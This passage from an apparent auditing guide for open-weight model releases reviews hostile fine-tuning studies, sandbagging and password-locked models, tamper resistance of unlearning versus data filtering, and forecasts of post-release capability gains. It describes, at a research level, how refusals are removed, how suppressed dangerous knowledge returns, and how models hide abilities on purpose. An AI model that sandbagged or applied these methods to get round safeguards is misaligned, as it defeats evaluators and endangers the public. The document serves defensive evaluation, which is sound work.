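| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher, even before fine-tuning |

The questions in TroubleshootingBench are the hardest to find online. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves but nobody had published in that form, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong.

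SecureBio ran four more tests, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test that Reflection AI later used on Beam. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

The model was weakest at debugging protocols. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss fell furthest short of experts there, so the team added training aimed at that skill, but the model still scored below experts. On the tacit knowledge test, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not raise the score.

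Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. That makes the improvement more worrying in one respect, because people who could never run OpenAI's training could do both. Their explanation also suggests that months of specialist training by a wealthy attacker would have added less than the headline figures imply, at least with the data this team had.

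The assessment relies heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had recently begun to treat a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, the auditor needs to know how far o3 was from the High threshold, which Wallace and colleagues do not report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area.

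### Results in cyber offence

The training made little difference to the model's ability in cyber offence. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent without hints on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

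Ending refusals and adding a browser, the two changes that had helped most in biology, added almost nothing in the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so ending refusals made no difference. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser 74 per cent of the time, and it found something useful in only 4 per cent of cases. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or giving up on a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security itself.

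The team tried three other ways to raise the scores. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model, had it propose several next steps and choose the best, and allowed it repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues report that none of the additional methods gained more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. But repeated attempts can go much further if the attacker makes enough of them, so the team estimated how many it would take to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. They fitted a curve of the form

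pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the success rate for one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts and *α* allows for attempts that resemble each other. If attempts are independent, *α* is 1 and this becomes the calculation from the previous section. The answer was 367 attempts.

A hypothetical example shows why *α* matters. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of challenges at the first attempt. If every new attempt were independent, seven attempts at each challenge would be enough to solve 75 per cent of them. If *α* is 0.31, it takes about 360. Real attempts are closer to the second case, because a model tends to solve some challenges nearly every time and others almost never, so retrying after a failure often fails again.

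Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and it depends on extending a fitted curve. They think hundreds of attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches open-source code for flaws on a private machine. That many failures against a live system would probably give the attacker away.

### Which way the study's choices bias its results

The study supports two conclusions, one about the worst that gpt-oss could do and one about how much it added to what other open-weight models could already do. A choice of method that makes one estimate too low can leave the other unchanged.

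| Choice | Estimate of the worst case | Estimate of what gpt-oss added |
|---|---|---|
| Left the other open-weight models without fine-tuning | No effect | Too high |
| Used simple scaffolding and small training sets | Too low | Unclear |
| Did not restore documents filtered out of the original training | Too low | Probably too low |
| Used OpenAI's own methods and private data | Too high for most attackers | Too high |
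| Did not fine-tune for AI self-improvement | No estimate | No estimate |

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss advantages that the other open-weight models did not get. They make a good argument that any rival matching it anyway was probably at least as capable. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss added little in August 2025, although test scores don't capture other differences, such as how easy a model is to run.

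The evidence about the worst case is weaker, because a well-funded attacker might have done better than the team did. The model had little more than a browser or a terminal, whereas other researchers have improved results with scaffolding that tracks a long task and hands parts of it to other agents. The cyber training set covered cryptography well but had no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and a determined attacker could train the model on similar documents.

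However, very few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or staff, so the result may well overstate what a lone extremist or small gang could achieve by fine-tuning gpt-oss. METR, which evaluates AI models, was among the outside groups that gave OpenAI feedback on the study.

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because the model was far from the High threshold and had already trained on many related tasks. OpenAI did test the released version and the version without refusals for this ability. Skipping the fine-tuning was a reasonable way to save effort in 2025, but an auditor would need to check that both reasons still hold before skipping it for a much stronger model.

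The cyber result is also out of date. Wallace and colleagues blame the failures mainly on poor general skill at long tasks, and newer models have far more of that skill. Beam, for instance, solved about half of Irregular's medium challenges without hostile fine-tuning. A model that uses its time and tools well might gain more from training on security tasks, because its remaining mistakes would be about security. It might also gain less if it already has the skills that such training teaches, so an auditor has to run the test again to find out.

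### The test of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller one, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its tests of both models, including a fine-tuning study meant to bring out their worst-case capabilities. The company also ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cyber offence, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

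The fine-tuning study was narrower than OpenAI's. The company trained its modified versions, which the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls "refusal-suppressed variants", only to comply with requests. This corresponds to the second row of the invented table above. The study tested what the models could already do once they stopped refusing, but not what they could learn from practice on dangerous tasks. The published accounts give no scores for the modified versions in biology, chemistry or cyber offence, so outsiders have to take the company's conclusion on trust.

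The general scores the company did publish partly support the conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent, while GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scored 82.7, so someone who wanted to turn a model into a hacking tool would have had better options. These scores are much less informative about biology, where specialised knowledge matters more.

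When a developer releases a family of models, the auditor should work out which model each attacker would choose, and fine-tune that one. Inkling has 975 billion weights and needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, even in compressed form. According to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model has 276 billion weights and can run in 180 gigabytes. It still does slightly better than Inkling on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems (80.2 per cent against 77.6), so an attacker with a limited budget who wanted programming skill would probably start from Inkling-Small. An attacker who wanted knowledge might pay for the larger model, which scored 43.9 per cent on a test of factual recall, compared with 20.6 for the smaller one.

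### Abilities that stay hidden until someone fine-tunes

Refusals are easy to notice, but a model can also give poor answers that look like its best, because of clumsy prompts, an unfamiliar format or deliberate sandbagging. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that testers would otherwise miss for these reasons. The best evidence comes from models in which researchers hid an ability on purpose.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of its ability fine-tuning recovered without it. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples often recovered all of it. Training on one task could also unlock other abilities, including some hidden behind different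 passwords. Reinforcement learning still often succeeded when the researchers had no worked examples and could only mark the model's answers.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built models that resisted elicitation better than the original password-locked ones. Careful prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team built models that underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. However, training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the models' full performance.

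That training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was hiding something. This hardly matters for a release decision, because an attacker who fine-tunes the model gets the improvement either way. The emergence law is also based on the observation that fine-tuning can improve abilities that were not hidden.

The results do not carry over to every model. These locks were installed by fine-tuning, and an ability that a model hides without being trained to might be harder to bring out. Good demonstrations may also not exist for the abilities that worry auditors most, especially those beyond human experts. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Its score then stays at zero whether it lacks the ability or never happens to show it. Hints can help the auditor find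 which step to train, as when a model fails a simulated network alone but finishes it with a hint at one step.

Auditors can also use password locks to check whether their fine-tuning can recover hidden abilities. One auditor hides a harmless skill behind a password in a copy of the model, and a colleague without the password tries to recover it with the money, data and time allowed for the real test. If the colleague fails, the fine-tuning was too weak, and a low score on a dangerous task after the same fine-tuning is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Success makes the low score more believable, but only for abilities that resemble the hidden one.

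The auditor should also compare the model's general scores before and after fine-tuning, because a botched training run can damage a model and make it look safe. During training, the auditor should plot the score on held-out tasks. If that score is still rising when the money runs out, the final figure is only a lower bound, as with token budgets.

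## Checking whether a removed capability can be brought back

Some developers claim that hostile fine-tuning would not bring out a dangerous ability in their model, because they have removed the ability or never let the model learn it. They may offer a low test score as evidence. The auditor has to find out how much work it would take someone else to restore the ability. This is the model's tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning or other modification a safeguard built into the weights can withstand.

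### Three ways to make an ability absent

With data filtering, the developer leaves out of the training data texts that would teach the model a dangerous subject. This has to happen before training, and correcting a mistake means training the model again.

In unlearning, the developer takes a model that already performs well on a subject and trains it further to do badly on that subject and normally on everything else. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, uses a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. It trains the model so that each harmful text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while the activity for harmless texts stays the same.

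In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one such method, TAR, in 2024, and Qi and colleagues questioned the durability of such safeguards the same year. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), both Qi's team and a later one led by Che found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run.

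Unlearning has a similar record. Of the methods Che and colleagues compared in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), circuit breaking resisted tampering best. But O'Brien and colleagues cite that paper and eight others as evidence that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and a few hundred take very little computing time.

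Researchers were not much more confident in 2026. Casper and colleagues still held that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. In July, Thinking Machines Lab called it an open research question whether developers could reduce dangerous specialist knowledge by choosing the training text or by training the model further.

### Lost knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A model that never learned a subject and one that retains knowledge of it but no longer uses it can both score about 25 per cent on a four-option test, because the score reflects only their output and the difference is in their weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact, so a little relevant training revives them. The password-locked models in the previous section were deliberate examples of this.

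Fine-tuning on harmless text can reveal whether a capability was removed or only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on general Wikipedia articles. The models soon began to answer questions about dangerous biology again. The articles could hardly have taught them the answers, so the models must have kept most of the knowledge. Models that had never been trained on the relevant biology did not improve. Ordinary users could therefore restore a suppressed ability by accident.

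### What data filtering achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it. The filters targeted biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The team tested the models' knowledge of this subject with the biology questions from WMDP.

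To build the filter, the team had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any text containing at least two of them. The strong version dropped every flagged text, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak version used a second program to check the flagged texts in the final stage and keep the harmless ones, so it removed only about 5 per cent there. That check took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

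WMDP's answers are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest one scores 46 per cent, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also wrote a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. An auditor who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have preferred circuit breaking, which was much easier to undo.

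Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. But the filter also removed a lot of legitimate science, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could affect a model in ways standard tests miss.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can make knowledge hard to restore.

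The attack was small in absolute terms, using less than 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training and taking about 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, it would cost less than $140, compared with a budget in the millions for the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

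They expect good data to be harder to get. WMDP reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a hazardous collection would probably take more expertise to assemble. This argument is reasonable for a lone attacker but weaker if a skilled team publishes a retrained model.

The experiment also does not show whether filtering works as well in stronger models. The team stopped training its models soon after they passed 50 per cent on WMDP, and the models are weaker than other open models of the same size. A frontier model knows far more general biology, so it might need fewer examples to learn what the filter removed.

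In addition to filtering, the team added rewritten documents with false information about the subject, expecting the model to become harder to retrain. This failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than propensities. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harm. They suspect this is because a model can be toxic or compliant without precise facts, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can catch.

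### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. Models with both safeguards also resisted some other attacks better than models with filtering alone. But no model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the abstract.

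The auditor should repeat the tests with a search tool, which also helped gpt-oss in biology, before accepting that a filtered model is harmless. The team argues that the model may add little, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That is true of looking up one fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones conflict and turn them into a plan.

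### How much text a filter has to remove

OpenAI made a milder cut when it trained gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same cut. The two models scored similarly on general science and mathematics tests. The team then trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss. Even after this, gpt-oss's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict.

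One explanation is that the cut did little. If a fact appears in 40 documents and a developer removes half of them, it will probably still appear in about 20, and a model can learn it from those. O'Brien's strong filter, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document.

Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more reassuringly, that if having half as much biology text made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. But this applies only to the kind of text that OpenAI halved. We can learn little from it about the hazardous documents that a separate filter removed from gpt-oss's training data, which an attacker would most want to restore. The comparison is also less controlled than O'Brien's, because gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differ in much more than their biology data.

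### Why cyber ability is harder to remove

Much of the knowledge needed for a biological attack is in specialist texts that a filter can recognise. The ability to carry out cyberattacks depends much more on understanding code. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to work out how the program handles unexpected input, and a programmer needs the same skill to fix the flaw. A developer can filter out manuals on breaking into networks, but removing the underlying skill would make the model worse at programming.

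An attacker also depends less on scarce data. A computer can immediately check whether an attack on a practice system worked, so a model can relearn the capability through reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. The high cost of good biology data, which is O'Brien's main reason for expecting filtering to keep working, gives much less protection here.

Three Chinese companies nevertheless announced models with reduced offensive cyber ability in October and November 2026.

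| Model | What the company removed | Evidence it gave | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber material from training text and practice tasks | Lower score on its own attack test | Promised by 4 November |
| Tencent's Hy4 | Material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing | Review by its own security specialists | Promised after the launch |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Cyber material meant for attack | Review by its own experts | Not published |

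The only figures came from Moonshot, and nobody had independently verified them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version whose hacking ability had not been reduced scored 90.5. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

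The reductions also came late in the model's development, during mid-training (between pretraining and post-training) and reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The company held back some further improvement, consistent with its stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but this is different from removing an ability.

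NIST, the American standards agency, published an evaluation of K3, the older model, by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. It gives some idea of what K3 could already do. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The evaluation did not test whether the reductions in K3.1 Pro would survive fine-tuning.

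*Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that Tencent kept material on identifying and fixing software flaws in Hy4's training data but excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. But many attacks begin with finding a flaw, so an attacker who fine-tunes Hy4 would have less to teach it. Tencent promised to publish the weights and system cards (documents describing a model and its tests) in the days after the launch on 4 November.

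Alibaba's model differs from the other two in an open-weight audit because the company kept the weights private, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them directly. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) describes how the company sorted cyber data by the intent of the task. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that Alibaba plans to release smaller open-weight Qwen4 models. If it uses the same filter on those, the question of whether a removed capability can be brought back will come up again.

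Press reports on the three models describe no attempt to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). That is plausible, but nobody can say how much protection the removal provides without a durability test.

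### Measuring recovery

To test whether the removal lasts, an auditor fine-tunes the model by increasing amounts and measures how much of the ability returns. The most useful comparison is a version of the model with nothing removed. Few developers will have trained a complete second model, but Moonshot evidently has a suitable version of K3.1 Pro, since it published that version's score. If no such version exists, the auditor can use a similar model from another developer, though the result will be less certain.

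Suppose *s*(*n*) is the model's score after *n* steps of fine-tuning, *u*(*n*) is the score of the comparison version after the same training, and *c* is the score for guessing. The share of the ability that has returned is

*R*(*n*) = (*s*(*n*) − *c*) / (*u*(*n*) − *c*).

The table shows two models with invented scores on a four-option test, so *c* is 25 per cent. The share recovered is in brackets.

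| Steps | Comparison version | Model with suppressed knowledge | Model with filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 26% (3%) | 26% (3%) |
| 30 | 60% | 46% (60%) | 26% (3%) |
| 300 | 61% | 58% (92%) | 28% (8%) |
| 3,000 | 63% | 62% (97%) | 34% (24%) |
| 10,000 | 65% | 64% (98%) | 41% (40%) |

Before fine-tuning, the two models look identical. After 30 steps, one has regained more than half of the ability, too quickly to have learned the subject from scratch. The other improves gradually as it trains on more data, much like a model learning the subject for the first time.

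The share recovered shows how well the removal worked, but the release decision depends on the score itself. If the capability threshold is 45 per cent, the model with suppressed knowledge crosses it within 30 steps. The filtered model is still below it after 10,000 steps, but its score is rising by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in steps. If that trend continued, it would cross the threshold at around 20,000 steps, which would cost less than $300 in computing time for a model as small as O'Brien's. The auditor should therefore keep raising the budget until it matches the budget of the attacker in the agreed profile.

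One kind of attack is not enough, because safeguards that resist one can fail against another. A reasonable set would include:

- fine-tuning on a safe proxy for the missing subject;
- fine-tuning on unrelated text, to reveal suppressed knowledge;
- reinforcement learning, where software can check success, as in cyber tasks;
- direct changes to the model's internal activity while it answers;
- the missing information in the prompt or through a search tool;
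- fine-tuning and supplied information together, which defeated every safeguard O'Brien's team tried.

The auditor should score each attack in at least two formats. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the internal activity of their filtered models, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores on separately rated answers did not. The models may have learned a better way to guess. If scores rise in only one format, the auditor should investigate before concluding that the knowledge has returned.

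Each attack needs several runs with different random seeds. O'Brien and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack four times on each model and reported the average and the spread. An auditor should also report the best run, retested on new questions, because an attacker can train several copies and keep the best one. Five attacks with four seeds each make 20 runs, which would cost about $2,700 for models the size of O'Brien's if every run took as long as theirs. A frontier model would cost much more to test, but the auditor can run every attack briefly and save the long runs for the attacks that recover the most.

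The auditor also needs to know what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at frontier developers that had publicly mentioned filtering and found that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. An auditor with access to the training data can search what remains for the facts that matter most. If many of them are still there, the low score probably has a cause other than filtering, and fine-tuning may bring the ability back quickly.

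## Estimating what later modification could add

By this stage, the auditor has a highest score for each dangerous ability, whether from the unmodified model, hostile fine-tuning or an attempt to restore something the developer removed. That score is only a lower bound on what someone will eventually reach, because it is the best result that one team got with its own elicitation budget, and other people can keep trying for years after the developer publishes the weights.

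Suppose the auditor tries a set of methods *M* and has a budget *B*. The audit then reports

*S* = the highest score from any method in *M* that costs no more than *B*.

Anyone who downloads the model can use the methods in *M* and any invented later, and may have more than *B* to spend. Because the weights stay the same, the highest score anyone has reached cannot fall unless luck or leaked test questions inflated it.

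For this reason, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommended treating all measurements of dangerous capabilities as lower bounds. Tse and colleagues write that simulated attacks on a model give a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. These attacks get closer to the worst case than ordinary tests, but they include only what the auditor thought of and had the resources to try, so their results are also lower bounds.

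### What can raise the score after release

Several things can take a model past its audited score:

- more fine-tuning, by someone with a larger budget than the auditor's;
- new data, such as a specialist collection that the auditor did not have;
- better training methods, which get more out of the same data;
- distillation, in which the model trains on the outputs of a stronger one;
- merging, which combines the weights of several models;
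- better scaffolding, which needs no change to the weights at all;
- cheaper computation, which makes most of the others more affordable.

An auditor can partly allow for the first two by spending more and collecting better data. The others are harder to allow for because they may depend on a teacher model or a program that nobody has built yet. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhangs" for cases where simple modifications raise a model well above its advertised abilities, and say researchers do not understand these overhangs well for open-weight models.

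### The distillation of Qwen and Llama

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta had already released, on reasoning that R1 had generated. The fine-tuning was a natural experiment in how much an outsider can add to published weights.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares models from before and after the distillation, tested in the same set-up. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7 per cent as Alibaba released it and 52.3 per cent after distillation. On the 2025 competition, the scores were 8.7 and 39.0 per cent. That competition took place after DeepSeek had published its models, so leaked questions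 cannot explain the improvement.

An auditor working before R1 existed would probably have missed much of what later modification could add. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 competition when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and 72.6 per cent when it was trained on R1's reasoning instead. So a skilled team with a good method but no stronger model to learn from would have reported a score about 26 points too low.

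In another example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of the company's existing base model on the 2024 competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The researchers rewarded the model only for correct final answers in the right format and gave it no worked examples of human reasoning.

Other teams soon built on the distilled models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a Skywork version of the distilled 7-billion-weight model that scored 69.8 per cent, up from 55.5. *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025) reports 76.7 per cent with a later distillation method, compared with 48.0 for DeepSeek's distillation and 13.3 for the original model. An auditor should treat these later gains more cautiously, because the competition has only 30 questions and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the random seed typically moved scores by 5 to 15 points. When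 they retested several models other teams had built from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, most of the claimed improvements were within that variation. Gains from fine-tuning on written reasoning were much more reliable.

Some of the improvement took very little data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, a model that beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics after fine-tuning on only 1,000 questions with written reasoning. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 questions with DeepSeek's versions, which were trained on far more data. At 32 billion weights, both models scored about 60 per cent on GPQA, the science test, but on the mathematics competition the model trained on the small data set scored 37 per cent and DeepSeek's scored 83. The starting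 versions of Qwen differed slightly, but the contrast suggests that a small fine-tuning run can produce nearly all of the available improvement on one task and less than half on another.

The improvements were also uneven. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that distillation improved the Qwen models by 9.5 per cent in logical reasoning but only 1.6 per cent overall. The Llama models gained 19.9 per cent in logical reasoning and 2.7 per cent overall, and several models got worse at understanding or writing text. A model's help with laboratory work therefore may not improve as fast as its mathematics. Cyber offence is more comparable to mathematics, because software can check whether an attack works much as it can check a mathematical answer.

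Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model with reduced hacking ability from the last section, is a partial example from 2026 of what later modification can add. Moonshot trained it from K3, which was already published, and it outscored K3 despite the reduction, so K3's weights had room for improvement. But Moonshot was working on its own model, with data and methods that outsiders may not have.

Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation cannot improve the strongest model in existence, because that model has no better teacher. This limit gives little protection to open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best of them are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a stronger teacher usually exists on the day of release.

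### Early estimates of cheap improvements

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to put different improvements on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some technique. If a model without that technique would need *C*′ to reach the same score, then

gain = *C*′ / *C*.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) measures the gain from a modification as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. It estimates gains from published results for tools, prompting, scaffolding, better fine-tuning data and ways of choosing among several answers. Most were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times, while fine-tuning typically cost less than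 1 per cent as much as the original training. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics.

An auditor can convert a modification's equivalent gain in training computation into points on a test. If a developer's models score 6 points higher for every tenfold increase in training computation, a modification equivalent to a fivefold increase adds 6 × log₁₀ 5, or about 4 points, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase adds about 8.

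These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The techniques were new when researchers applied them to models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, but many are now standard, so a competent audit already includes them and should not count their gains again. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and warned that researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their methods look best. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the total. Their work is good evidence that cheap improvements kept appearing after training, but an auditor needs newer measurements to estimate how large the next ones will be.

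### Extending the trend from several budgets

The auditor can get such measurements by fine-tuning the model at several budgets and extending the trend. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 60, and the results, which are invented, are as follows:

| Spent on fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 |
| $10,000 | 48 |
| $100,000 | 51 |
| $1 million | 54 |

The first seven points may come largely from ending refusals, which can happen only once, so the auditor leaves the unmodified score out of the trend. After that, each tenfold increase in spending adds three points. With *b* as the budget in millions of dollars, the trend is

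score = 54 + 3 × log₁₀ *b*.

On this trend, a score of 60 costs $100 million, a hundred times the budget of an attacker with $1 million.

That attacker can wait, however. If the cost of a given improvement falls by a factor of *r* each year, someone with a budget of *b* million dollars reaches the threshold after

*t* = log(100 / *b*) / log *r* years.

| Budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
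|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $50 million | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

The two rates come from estimates for pretraining, and the cost of fine-tuning for a dangerous skill may fall much faster or slower. It may also fall unevenly. The cost of fine-tuning for mathematics probably fell sharply on the day DeepSeek published R1, because anyone could then use R1's reasoning as training data.

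The trend is also very sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the true scores at $10,000 and $1 million were 47 and 55, reaching the threshold would cost about $18 million. If they were 49 and 53, it would cost about $3.2 billion. If costs fell threefold each year, the attacker with $1 million would have to wait 2.6 years in the first case and 7.3 in the second. An error of one point at each end is easy to make on a test with a few hundred questions. The auditor should therefore report the whole range of dates and, because release is permanent, plan for the earliest.

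### When the score jumps

A straight-line forecast is accurate only if the next tenfold increase in spending improves performance as much as the last one did, which may not be true of an emergent capability. For example, the attack described earlier in this report requires ten correct steps in a row. Suppose fine-tuning raises the success rate for each step from 0.80 at $10,000 to 0.85 at $100,000 and 0.90 at $1 million. The success rate for the whole attack then rises from 11 to 20 to 35 per cent, an average gain of 12 percentage points. Adding another 12 points gives a forecast of 47 per cent at $10 million. But if the rate for each step continues its trend and reaches 0.95, the whole attack will succeed 60 per cent of the time.

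These results contain two warnings. The gains in the whole-task score are growing, from 9 points to 15, and the single-step scores show why. A third possible warning is a wide spread between training runs, which Zhao and colleagues saw near the model size at which a skill first appeared. If one copy out of four does far better than the rest at $100,000, the others may do as well at a higher budget.

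The auditor can look for these signs fairly cheaply. Runs at $10,000 and $100,000 together add 11 per cent to the cost of a $1 million run, and three runs at each budget add 33 per cent. Keeping the results for individual tasks also helps, because a task that the model never solved at one budget and occasionally solves at the next can be an early sign of a jump that does not show in the average.

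Sometimes a change in method causes a jump in performance. During R1's early training, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 steps, and performance then jumped. A forecast from the earlier steps would have missed this. An auditor can vary the limits on answer length, tools and repeated attempts at each budget to check whether one of them is lowering the score.

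None of these checks will catch every jump in capability. As with forecasts from weaker models, flat scores at every budget tested do not rule out a jump at a slightly larger budget than those tested.

### Retraining by well-funded companies

An estimate based only on an attacker's budget can be too low, because attackers can build on modifications that others have paid for. A biology company might retrain an open-weight model to design medicines, spend far more than the seven-figure sum in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, and publish the new weights for other scientists to use. An attacker could then remove the refusals from the company's version for very little money.

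METR raises almost exactly this case in its review of OpenAI's method, noting that major retraining by a biology start-up that then released the weights would have been outside the study's threat model. The review was narrow because OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

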